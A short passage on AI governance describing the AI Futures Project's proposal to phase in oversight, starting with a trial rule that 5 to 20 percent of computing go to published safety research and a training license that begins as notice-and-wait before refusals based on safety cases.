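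The AI Futures Project would begin with the simple rules and move toward limits on risk as assessors gained experience. It suggests that companies and the government immediately try out a requirement to devote 5 to 20 percent of computing to published safety research, partly to learn how to enforce it. A training license could develop in the same order. At first, developers would give notice and wait a short, fixed period. The office would start refusing licenses based on safety cases only after it had a record of judging them well.
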